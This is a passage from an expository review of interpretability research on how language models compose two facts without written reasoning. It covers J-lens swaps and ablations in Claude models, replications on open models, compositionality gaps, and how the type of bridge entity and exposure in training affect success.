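Failed swaps are harder to interpret. The direct route may have been stronger, or the J-lens vector may have captured only part of the model's representation of the spider, so that the swap redirected only part of the compositional contribution. The choice of lens matters, since swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit lens or tuned lens vectors in all three models.

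In a separate test with 112 pairs of entities, J-lens swaps were much less successful when the name had more than one token, but swaps with the template lens, which has a vector for each whole word, were not. For example, the model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Exchanging the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but exchanging the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of their names, "tch" and "beeth", did not. The 70% rate for single-token entities is therefore weak evidence of how well J-lens swaps would work on questions about singers and their mothers.

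Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 prompts correctly without any intervention, so the results only show how the model handles questions it can answer.

### Whether the swap carries the answer with it

In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate entity took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" overlapped with those for "8" and "6", swapping the animals could change the answer without a second lookup, but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

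This is good evidence that the model typically uses the bridge entity before it computes the answer. But both swaps could act at the same depth on some questions without the median showing it, and the comparison excludes trials in which the bridge swap failed.

An arithmetic prompt can also test whether the inserted vector already contains the final answer. To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped 21 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the most likely output became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they swapped 42 with 63 instead, the most likely output became 70, which is 63 + 7. If the vector for 63 had contained the final answer, both swaps would have produced the same output. The model evidently applied the remaining steps to the inserted number.

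The steps also appeared in the same order without the J-lens. On Opus 4.5, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts with different intermediate values and added the difference between two averages at a single layer. Changing the first intermediate value flipped the answer at around 71% of the model's depth, changing the second at around 79%, and changing the final result only in the last few layers. The J-lens first shows each number at these same depths, which supports using it to tell when each step happens, although this task requires calculation rather than the recall of two facts.

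### One swap for many questions

If the second hop works by passing an entity to whatever lookup the question requires, the same replacement should work for any relation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with single-fact prompts that name the entity, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". These prompts test only the lookup that a second hop would need. The researchers swapped "France" with "China" across a band of intermediate layers, in the same way for every question. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

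The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four entities and four relations. Four entities form 12 ordered pairs, so there were 12 swaps for each of the 16 relations, or 192 in total. The replacement's answer became the most likely output in 76 swaps (40%). Doubling the amounts subtracted and added raised this to 101 (53%). With the coordinates 3 and 0.5 from the spider example, a double-strength swap would produce −2 and 5.5, so the extra successes come from hidden states further from those of an ordinary run.

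Success at normal strength varied greatly by category:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96, mostly months |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

More than half of the successes therefore came from countries. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original entity, and the replacement's answer often appeared lower in the ranking. Gurnee and colleagues think these swaps pushed in the right direction but not far enough. They also found that swaps worked better when the hidden state was similar to the original entity's J-lens vector before the intervention. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

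They offer two explanations for the number words. The model may handle small numbers by a process that does not use J-lens vectors, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for number tokens. In the arithmetic prompt, exchanging the computed values 21 and 42 changed the answer, but exchanging 4 and 17, which the prompt states, had almost no effect, and exchanging 7 had only a partial one. Perhaps the model reads stated numbers directly from their tokens in the early layers, and the format that the J-lens detects is mainly used for results the model has worked out. The bridge entity of a two-hop question is always such a result, so the low overall rate of 40% may understate how well swaps work on bridges. This is only suggestive, because the evidence comes from a single arithmetic prompt.

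Swaps work across relations, which is evidence against the idea that they insert one particular answer, since the vector for "China" would have to contain the capital, the language and the continent all at once. They could still work through a looser association, in which a general Chinese quality combines with a signal for the kind of answer requested, as in Nanda's example of champagne and Paris.

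### Which part of the representation changes the answer

J-lens vectors make up only a small part of a hidden state, so the model might also represent the bridge entity in other directions that matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took the bridge-entity probes they had built without the lens and split each one into two parts. The J-lens part is the best approximation of the probe as a weighted sum of 25 J-lens vectors with no negative weights, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that approximation from the probe.

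They then swapped one part at a time on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What they swapped | Share of the probe's variance | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two names | – | 60% |
| J-lens part of the probe | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the remainder, later layers could compute the new entity from it and write that entity into the J-lens directions. To prevent this, they held the original bridge entity's coordinates at their values from an ordinary run. This reduced the success rate from 28% to 6% (last row), so the remainder changes the answer mostly through the J-lens directions.

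The model receives conflicting information in both the second row and the last. Suppose the bridge is China and the replacement is France. In the second row, the J-lens part represents France while the remainder initially still represents China, and the answer usually follows France. In the last row, the J-lens part represents China while the remainder represents France, and the answer almost never follows France. When the two parts disagree, the second hop evidently depends much more on the J-lens part. The remainder may still play a role in an ordinary run, when both parts represent the same entity.

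In another analysis, Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph for the arithmetic prompt with J-lens vectors as its nodes. Most of the influence on the output passed through the parts of the hidden states that these vectors did not cover. The computed values 21 and 42 appeared as nodes, but the multiplier 2 did not. The J-lens directions therefore seem to hold results that later steps use, while much of the computation that produces and uses those results takes place elsewhere.

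Patrick Butlin and three co-authors question what the strong influence of these vectors shows. Their response appears in a collection that Anthropic invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model writes, so we should expect it to find influential directions even if these have little else in common and act through separate mechanisms. The gap between countries and number words fits this view and is a reason not to assume that results for one kind of entity apply to another.

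Selection cannot fully explain the two-hop results, though. The lens selects the vector for "France" because it makes the model more likely to write "France" in ordinary text, not because it produces the right answer when France is an unnamed step in a question about something else. Butlin and his co-authors also call the finding far from trivial and accept it as strong evidence that the model can use some representations flexibly in this way.

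### Removing J-lens content

A swap shows that the bridge entity can influence the answer, but not that the model depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also removed J-lens content. At each token position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the hidden state's component along each of them. They kept the components for any tokens among the ten most likely outputs of the ordinary run, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from writing its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

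The heavy version of the ablation reduced accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to almost zero. On ordinary documents, the ablation changed the predicted next word much less at most positions. One prediction it did disrupt depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, which resembles a naturally occurring two-hop question. Without the J-lens content, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

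The contrast with single-fact questions is less clear than this suggests. Gurnee and colleagues tested 14 tasks. Even the heavy ablation had almost no effect on several that require at most one step of recall or a simple judgement, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU, finding answers in a given passage, and classifying sentiment. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, as it did on the two-hop prompts. Many trivia questions require only one fact, so the number of hops cannot fully explain the results.

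The answer format could matter as much, since MMLU lists the possible answers while TriviaQA requires the model to produce one. Trivia questions also often identify something by description, which may require the same kind of inference as a first hop. A cleaner comparison would apply the ablation to the 50 two-hop prompts and to one-hop versions that name the bridge entity, such as "The number of legs on a spider is". If J-lens content matters mainly for connecting two facts, the model should still answer the one-hop versions correctly.

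On mathematical word problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. This would be expected if the removed content includes intermediate results, because a model that has written a result down can read it again from the text. But removing ten vectors at every position may also remove the requested relation or other useful information, so the collapse on two-hop prompts does not show that losing the bridge entity was the only cause.

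A narrower experiment removed only the inferred entity. Each prompt hinted at an entity without naming it. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower hinted at France. The model then had to name either the country described or a different country. Both tasks require the model to infer the entity, and the second also requires it to use the entity for something other than naming it. The researchers kept the 63 items on which the model did both tasks reliably.

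Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in the layers between roughly 38% and 54% of the model's depth hardly affected its ability to name France. But it made the model about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name another country. Removing an equally large component for a different country had a much smaller effect. Removing "France" between 75% and 92% of the depth made the model less likely to name France in both tasks, presumably because those layers prepare the output. The J-lens representation in the earlier layers thus seems to matter when the model has to use an inferred entity in a further step, although this experiment tested avoiding a name rather than looking up a second fact.

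### Replications on open models

In the invited commentary, Nanda reports a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They computed a J-lens from 25 text sequences and measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the bridge entity in two-hop questions at first seemed to have a weak but real effect, but when they compared it with swapping the answer directly, the answer swap was more effective throughout. In the Claude experiments, by contrast, the bridge swap took effect at shallower layers.

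Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. They included pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may differ by little more than a direction for "capital city". If so, the swap could change the answer without a second lookup. A related possibility is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are so similar that replacing one approximates replacing the other.

If Nanda is right, the Qwen result neither confirms nor refutes two-step recall, but it does reveal a weakness in tests that rely on countries. Swaps on Claude also worked best for countries, and some of that success may come from similar vectors. The timing comparison on Claude gives a single median for all the questions, so it does not show whether questions about countries would pass on their own. The change from "8" to "6" is more convincing because there is no obvious reason for an animal's vector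 to resemble the number of its legs.

Nanda nevertheless accepts the main claim that models store intermediate results in a shared format, and considers the swaps on multi-step questions some of the strongest evidence for it. The Qwen replication succeeded for intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and for misspelled words, but failed for rhyming and arithmetic. Nanda suggests it may have failed because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. The arithmetic failure matters because the clearest evidence that later steps in Claude use the inserted value comes from an arithmetic prompt.

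*J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another test on an open model, GPT-2. It failed to replicate Gurnee and colleagues' claim that the lens corrects for the different format of early layers. This result bears more on the lens than on the swaps, and GPT-2 is a poor model for studying two-hop questions because it seldom answers them correctly.

Harder questions whose answers do not resemble the bridge entity would give a fairer test on open models. Compute is not a major obstacle. Nanda reports computing a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about 15 times as many parameters, from four text sequences in about an hour on eight GPUs, and the lens seemed to perform reasonably well.

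## Composed answers and directly associated answers

Swapping the bridge entity failed to produce the new answer in about 30% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because the model answered those questions from a stored association between question and answer (the direct route) rather than through the bridge entity (the compositional route).

The direct route differs from guessing because it depends on the head entity. A model that answers "English" whenever a question asks for someone's language will often be right. Such guesses stay the same when the head entity changes. Shi tested for them in Qwen2.5-7B by taking two-hop questions whose single facts the model knew and replacing the head entity with one that has a different bridge. The model still gave the original answer to 7.9% of the questions, so guessing could explain only a small share of its correct answers.

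The direct route also differs from memorising one sentence. A model that has memorised "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is Lula" as a string of words may be unable to answer when the question is worded differently. An association between the song and Lula would still work with the new wording.

### Eighteen tasks and their compositionality gap

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both routes in 18 tasks that each combine two functions. Nine tasks chain two facts, for example by going from a landmark to its country and then to that country's capital. Three translate a word's antonym, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". The other six involve arithmetic, reversed spelling or colours.

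Each prompt gives ten solved examples and a new input, without naming the relations. For example, after ten films paired with their directors' birth years, the prompt gives only "Cape Fear", and the correct answer is 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out the relations to avoid biasing the model towards the compositional route. This format also makes it unlikely that a correct answer comes from a memorised sentence, because few texts contain a film title followed only by the director's birth year.

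The compositionality gap in Llama 3 3B ranged from 20 to 100%, depending on the task. Tasks whose single steps the model knew well were no easier for it to compose (r² = 0.00, where r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for). Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% → 39% |
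| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap did not shrink between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. The reasoning models had smaller gaps, but they could use up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so this result is not evidence of better latent composition.

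Part of the gap may come from the prompt format. When the prompt began with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2.", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Without the instruction, models may therefore have failed in some cases because they could not work out the task from ten examples. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Detkov and colleagues still found the gap when they tested open models in 2026.

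### Where the intermediate step shows

To compare the routes, Khandelwal and Pavlick used only examples for which Llama 3 3B answered each step and the composition correctly. They excluded six tasks with fewer than ten such examples, including the one closest to the "Superstition" question, which goes from a song to its artist to the artist's birth year.

They applied the logit lens at every layer and every token from the input to the end of the prompt, and recorded the best rank of each entity's first token. They measured reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. On the compositional route, the reciprocal rank should peak first for the input, then for the intermediate step, then for the answer.

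This sequence was clear when the model gave the Spanish for a word's antonym. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign of the director before the year appeared. Nearly all examples within each task followed the same pattern.

In 82% of examples across all tasks, the intermediate step either never reached the top ten or reached first or second place at some layer. The figure was between 77 and 85% in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick take this split as a sign of two distinct mechanisms, but the scale would produce much of it anyway, because the middle range covers only ranks 3 to 10 in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 88% of examples would fall into these two groups. The consistency within the antonym and film tasks is better evidence of two mechanisms.

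The presence of an intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), so the model could apparently answer correctly either by composing the two hops or by direct association. When all tasks were pooled, intermediate steps were clearer in correct answers than in wrong ones, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this difference mostly to the mix of tasks. Within single tasks, the lens often showed the intermediate step even when the final answer was wrong.

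### A single shift from input to answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model takes the direct route when one fixed shift leads from every input to its answer. For each task, they looked for the vector t that best satisfies

y ≈ x + t

where x is the average input embedding of the input's tokens and y is the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. With least squares, the best t is the average of y − x. They fitted it on 100 examples and used the remaining ones to measure the cosine similarity between x + t and y.

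A two-dimensional example with invented vectors shows why a single shift fits some tasks better than others. Let "hot" be (1, 0), "cold" (−1, 0), "caliente" (1, 2) and "frío" (−1, 2). Translating either English word into Spanish takes the same shift, (0, 2), so one shift fits both perfectly. For the antonym in Spanish, moving "hot" to "frío" takes a shift of (−2, 2), while moving "cold" to "caliente" takes (2, 2). The average is again (0, 2), which moves "hot" to "caliente", the opposite of the right answer. Switching to the antonym takes opposite shifts for the two words in a pair, so no single shift works for both.

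In Llama 3 3B, the intermediate step was weaker on tasks that a single shift fitted better (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. The relationship was much weaker (r² = 0.30) when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a Patchscope.

The correlation has another possible explanation. Since t is the average of y − x, the predicted answer is

x + t = ȳ + (x − x̄)

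where ȳ and x̄ are the averages over the fitted examples. If all the answers have similar vectors, ȳ alone will be close to each of them, and the fit will be good even if the input contributes nothing. Directors' birth years mostly fall within a few decades, so their first tokens may well have similar vectors. The averaged embeddings of "Cape" and "Fear", on the other hand, can hardly contain the year in which Scorsese was born.

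Consistent with this explanation, the fit of the second relation alone, which has the same answers as the full task, was also strongly related to the intermediate signal (r² = 0.51), while the fit of the first relation was not (r² = 0.02). The type of answer may therefore account for part of the correlation. Comparing each fit with a prediction that ignores the input would show how much.

### From "no bridge found" to "no bridge computed"

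The claim that the model takes the direct route from film to year rests on an argument with several steps:

1. When the model answers correctly, the lens does not find the director at any layer or position examined.
2. If the model had computed the director, at least one of those hidden states would represent that person.
3. If a hidden state represented the director, the lens would find the first token of the name.
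4. The model therefore did not compute the director.
5. A correct answer reached without computing the director comes from a direct association.

Pan and colleagues make a similar inference in their survey. They write that questions prone to shortcuts bypass the bridge representation "entirely", and they base this on a study that used Patchscopes.

The weakest step is the assumption that the lens would detect the director. A director's name has several tokens, while an antonym is usually a common word and often a single token. The antonym task, which has the clearest signature, therefore also has an intermediate step that is easier to detect. Ease of detection cannot explain every difference between tasks, however. Two arithmetic tasks, which add 10 or 100 to a number and then double it, had different signatures even though their intermediate steps are of the same kind.

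Shi's results show how much the logit lens can miss. Qwen2.5-7B could name the author for 1,302 works. At the end of "[title] was written by", the lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens in 78% of cases. At the end of the description in "The person who wrote [title] died in", it did so in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. Yet the model gave the right place of death for 27% of the 758 questions tested. By that argument, nearly all of these answers would have come from the direct route. That is possible, but Shi's attention-blocking experiment on other chains suggests that the model often uses information from the end of the description.

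The model may represent the bridge entity in directions that do not correspond to words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, most of the variance of the bridge-entity probes lay outside the J-lens part, but that remainder influenced the answer mainly through the J-lens directions. If this also holds for Llama, a J-lens should detect any bridge that strongly influences the answer. The logit lens could still miss it, because it is less reliable in earlier layers. Applying the J-lens to the film task would therefore be a stronger test than the two reading methods used so far.

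The assumption that the model must represent the director at one of the examined positions is safer, because Khandelwal and Pavlick searched every position from the film title onward. Their search could still miss cases where the model represents several possible directors and none of them ranks highly.

The last step, which infers a direct association from a missing director, overlooks the possibility that the model guessed. A film's title can suggest its era, and the era suggests when its director was born. Suppose a model knew both facts for 500 films and had a 4% chance of guessing each director's exact birth year. It would get 20 answers right without composing the facts or using a direct association, which is twice the minimum for keeping a task in the analysis.

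Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran a causal check, using pairs of tasks that share the first function but differ in the second. For example, one run translates the antonym of a word into German, and another translates the antonym of a different word into Spanish. They took a hidden state from the German run, at a point where the lens showed the antonym, and inserted it at layer 18 of the Spanish run. If the word in the German run is "hot" and the inserted state represents "cold", the output of the Spanish run should move towards "frío".

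In the antonym tasks, the measure for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, while the measure for the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym rose by 0.20. This supports the view that later layers apply the second function to the antonym, but the patch mostly removed the old answer and only sometimes produced the new one. The measure for the German translation of the inserted antonym also rose by 0.24, so the inserted state carried either that answer or the instruction to translate into German.

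The patches had less effect where the lens had shown no intermediate step, as expected if the model was not using one. But the inserted states always represented the step in a form the lens could read, and they might also have little effect on a model that normally uses another form. This check could not include the film task, because no other task begins by finding a director. The only evidence for a direct route in that task comes from the two reading methods, which make it plausible but do not rule out an intermediate step that they failed to detect.

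Whether a model identifies the intermediate entity may also depend on how the prompt phrases the question. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 100 questions about capitals that spelled out both relations, as in "the capital of the state containing Dallas". Only one graph lacked features for the unnamed state or country. A model that gets 1942 directly from "Cape Fear" after ten examples might still identify Scorsese when asked for "the birth year of the director of Cape Fear".

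Showing that a model links the first entity directly to the answer requires positive evidence of that link, as well as evidence that the intermediate entity is absent. Pan and colleagues describe 2024 work by Ju and colleagues that traced failures of knowledge editing to neurons linking the first entity of a chain directly to the last. Accuracy also drops on test sets that exclude entity pairs a model could have memorised.

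### Two routes on the same prompt

The two routes can run together, as the extra edge from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph suggests. Measuring what each contributes takes four runs, with both routes intact, with each one blocked, and with both blocked. Let S be the score of "Lula" minus the score of the strongest competitor, so that the model answers correctly whenever S is above zero. The values here are invented:

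| Bridge entity | Direct association | S |
|---|---|---|
| blocked | blocked | −1 |
| intact | blocked | 2 |
| blocked | intact | 1 |
| intact | intact | 4 |

The compositional route adds 3, the direct route adds 2, and together they add 5. Blocking either one alone doesn't change the answer. If together they added less than 5, the routes would partly duplicate each other.

The 2026 study *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* measured two routes in this spirit, though for single facts that change over time. In "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the right answer is Real Madrid, while for 2020 it is Juventus. The researchers tested four models of about 8 billion parameters on questions the models answered correctly. They blocked attention to the year from one part of the prompt at a time and measured the change in the answer's probability:

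Δp = p(answer, attention blocked) − p(answer, ordinary run)

Blocking the year from the player's name in the early to middle layers lowered the answer's probability, as did blocking it from the last position from the middle layers onward. The year affects the answer by these two routes. Copying the state at the name from one year's prompt into another's raised the score of the first year's team and lowered the score of the second year's team, while the scores of the player's other teams hardly changed. A general "year" component, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect.

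The models used both routes for most questions, and the two contributions were additive. The balance between the routes depended on the relation and was similar in all four models. If the same is true of two-hop questions, classifying whole tasks as compositional or direct hides the mixture of routes within each prompt.

The two routes are harder to separate in two-hop questions. The year and the player are separate words, so blocking attention to the year separates the routes. In the "Superstition" question, both routes start from the song title, so blocking attention to it would block both. An experimenter has to intervene on the bridge entity while leaving everything else about the song in place, which requires a good estimate of how the model represents the bridge.

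LEGIBLE, Shi's method for training a model to represent a described entity like a named one, offers a way around this problem. Shi used it on first facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, such as a person's country. The training added no new information and never included the second relations used in the test. On 203 questions whose single facts the model knew, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Since LEGIBLE training gave the model no direct associations with the tested answers, the gain must have come mainly through the bridge. This result shows how much composition can add when the bridge is in a usable form, but not how much it contributed before the training.

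Even a precise intervention can give a misleading share if a model holds several copies of the same information. Yavuz tested this on chains such as *The Lion King* → Simba → Scar in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying the activations of 12 selected MLP neurons from the first-hop question into the two-hop question made the model begin its answer with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 chains, while copying those of 12 random neurons never did.

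In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group of neurons made the model prefer the bridge, two smaller groups with no neurons in common could each do so alone. Switching off one of these groups might leave the model's behaviour unchanged because the other is sufficient, and the first group's measured contribution would then be too small. On average, the effect of a group of neurons was also about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

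The opposite error, overestimating a route's contribution, is also possible. In a separate test on questions about capitals, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The answer depended on these neurons being active, but they apparently carried no information about the particular country. Measuring a route only by setting neurons to zero could count this general support as part of the route's contribution. Replacing a bridge entity with one from another question is therefore a safer way to estimate what it contributes.

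## How entity type and relation type affect success

A model's success on two-hop questions depends heavily on what the questions are about. Models answer some kinds of question correctly nearly every time and get others wrong nearly every time, so two studies can report very different overall accuracy just because they chose different facts.

### Differences between composition types in TwoHopFact

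The rates that Yang and colleagues measured for LLaMA-2 are averages across the 52 composition types in their dataset, and the rates for individual types differ widely. For each type, they found the layer with the highest success rate and called the evidence strong if that rate exceeded 80%. For prompts that passed the tests for both hops, they set the threshold at 64% (80% of 80%). The table gives the number of types with strong evidence.

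| Test | Threshold | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 80% | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| First hop, relation substitution | 80% | 21 | 27 | 38 |
| Second hop | 80% | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Both hops, entity substitution | 64% | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Both hops, relation substitution | 64% | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In the 70B model, 12 types pass the 64% threshold for both hops, although only 5 pass the threshold for the second hop alone. For example, a type with rates of 95% and 70% on the separate tests can reach about 66% on both. Yang and colleagues summarize the two-hop rate for these 12 types as above 80%, but their count used the 64% threshold.

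One of the most successful types is "president of anthem's country". Depending on the model and the substitution, 87 to 100% of its prompts pass the first-hop test, and 82 to 89% pass the second-hop test. For "founder of person's undergraduate university", 81 to 86% pass the second-hop test. The anthem questions may be easier than they look. One asks who leads the country with the anthem "Azat u ankakh Artsakh", a title that contains the country's name.

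Choosing the best layer for each type also inflates the counts, especially for small types. The smallest type in the dataset has 31 prompts. If its true success rate at some layer were 70%, its measured rate there would have a 13% chance of exceeding 80%, and the 70B model has 80 layers to choose from.

### Countries and years as bridge entities

Yang and colleagues' follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose head and answer entities might have appeared together in training text. It also excluded questions that a model could answer by guessing or by matching part of a name, which should rule out cases like the Artsakh anthem.

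They then measured what they call latent composability, the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing out the steps, among those for which it knows both facts. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. One question with a year as its bridge asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States.

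The models also represented the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question where they combined the two hops well, which suggests that some of the failures on years begin at the first hop. But this is only a correlation, and the tools for reading hidden states may detect countries more easily than years.

The type of bridge entity also limits which second relations a question can use. For example, countries have capitals and currencies, and years have Olympic hosts and Nobel laureates. The gap between 80% and 5% could therefore come from the second fact as much as from the bridge entity.

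### Accuracy of newer models

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, used questions from Wikidata for which the model knew each individual fact. They screened out shortcuts with the same two checks as Biran and colleagues. Detkov and colleagues also used only Wikidata facts that the model knew, and excluded chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* mostly uses numbers as bridge entities, such as a person's age at death or an element's atomic number. The rates in brackets are for prompts with filler numbers after the question.

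| Source | Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 35% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | 41% | – |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | 37–64% | – |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4 | 17% (31%) | 5% (7%) |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% (60%) | 18% (34%) |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the questions differ and Greenblatt did not exclude questions about facts that a model lacked. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single-fact questions correctly, so missing knowledge probably explains few of the errors by models of that generation. Newer models are not always better at the composed questions, since Opus 4.5 did worse on them than Opus 4.

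If a model made each link between two facts with the same probability, its three-hop accuracy would be the square of its two-hop accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro with filler, this gives 36%, close to the measured 34%. The same calculation gives 22% for four hops, but every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Detkov and colleagues found at most 12% accuracy for four or more hops, compared with the 26% expected at four hops from their best two-hop rate. Chains of four or more hops therefore fail more often than independent errors at each link would explain.

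Limited model depth is a possible reason. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two to four hops. The layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data needed grew exponentially. Teaching the shorter chains first reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem.

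More recent models can follow much longer chains in at least one kind of task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that, without a written chain of thought, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten hops, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The task probably gives the links in the prompt, so the result is better evidence of following a chain than of recalling its facts. Claude Opus 4.5 also completed two and three hops perfectly when Greenblatt's prompt contained tables of all the possible facts and repeated the problem.

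### Familiar entities and exposure in training

Countries appear in text far more often than most singers or films, so models may have learned facts about them better. Greenblatt tested a subset of two-hop questions that seemed to use better-known facts. With filler, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The subset covered only chemical elements and the order in which US states joined the union, so the relation type changed along with the familiarity of the facts.

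Experiments by Detkov and colleagues offer some further evidence that familiar names help. Models answered 4 to 29% of six-hop questions correctly when the prompt stated the facts under invented names, and 36 to 71% when it used the real names. They answered only 2 to 6% from memory alone, but they may still have recalled some of the individual facts, so familiar names may not account for the whole gain.

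Unfamiliarity cannot easily explain the poor results for years, because a year like 1984 appears very often in text. A more important factor may be how often the training text uses an entity as an unnamed link between two others. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* tested this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a named friend and enemy, and a biography with six attributes, such as a birthday and a university. Only some of the people also appeared in composed facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend.

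GPT-2 learned the single facts about both groups of people, with up to 97% accuracy. On two-hop questions, it reached up to 76% accuracy for the people who appeared in composed facts but only 1 or 2% for the others, whichever kind of composed text the researchers added. Composed text that always named the bridge entity helped neither group. Text that left it unnamed raised accuracy for the people in composed facts to 54% when written as ordinary sentences and to 71% in a structured format.

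This is direct evidence that exposure matters, because both groups contain the same type of entity with the same attributes. But the composed text may have stated some of the tested answers, in which case the model could have learned them as direct associations. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% even for the exposed people. The researchers conclude that the training created associations for particular entities rather than a general ability to compose.

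Direct associations of this kind cannot readily explain the 80% for countries, because Yang and colleagues designed their follow-up to exclude them. A model could instead have learned to use the second fact from training examples with other head entities, which was enough for the small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained.

Facts about countries probably appear as second hops in training text much more often than facts about people. Thousands of texts may connect different companies, cities or films to France and then to its language or capital, so the same few facts about France repeatedly serve as second hops. Few texts connect a song to its singer and then to the singer's mother. This explanation is also consistent with poor results for years, because few texts connect a person's birth year to that year's Olympic host. Nobody has tested it on a large model by counting such connections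 in the training text.

### The number of entities and the length of their names

A type with few members, such as countries, may be easier than a large one, such as people, mainly because each member serves as the bridge entity more often in training, rather than because the model has fewer candidates to distinguish. Judged by the number of candidates alone, birth years should be at least as easy as countries, since there are about 200 countries and most living celebrities were born in one of fewer than 100 years. In the GPT-2 experiment, accuracy differed by more than 70 percentage points between people with and without composed facts, even though both groups belonged to the same type.

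Name length may also affect success, since many country names are a single token, while Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into two. But short names alone do not make composition possible. The invented people and cities in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* had single-token names in Llama 3, and the fine-tuned models still could not combine two facts about them. Longer names might make composition harder in settings more favorable to it.

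There is little reason to expect the length of the bridge entity's name to have a large effect, because the model never has to write that name. Long names did make J-lens swaps on Claude less successful, but the lens caused that difficulty.

### How text usually states the second fact

A model may have stored the second fact only under a particular wording. Texts usually say that "the 1984 Summer Olympics" took place in Los Angeles, so a model may link the city to the event's full name and be unable to retrieve it from a separate representation of the year 1984. Familiar wording can also make a question easier, which Greenblatt considered when choosing questions. Texts so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the "17th US president" that the description works almost like a name, and a question containing it is close to a one-hop question.

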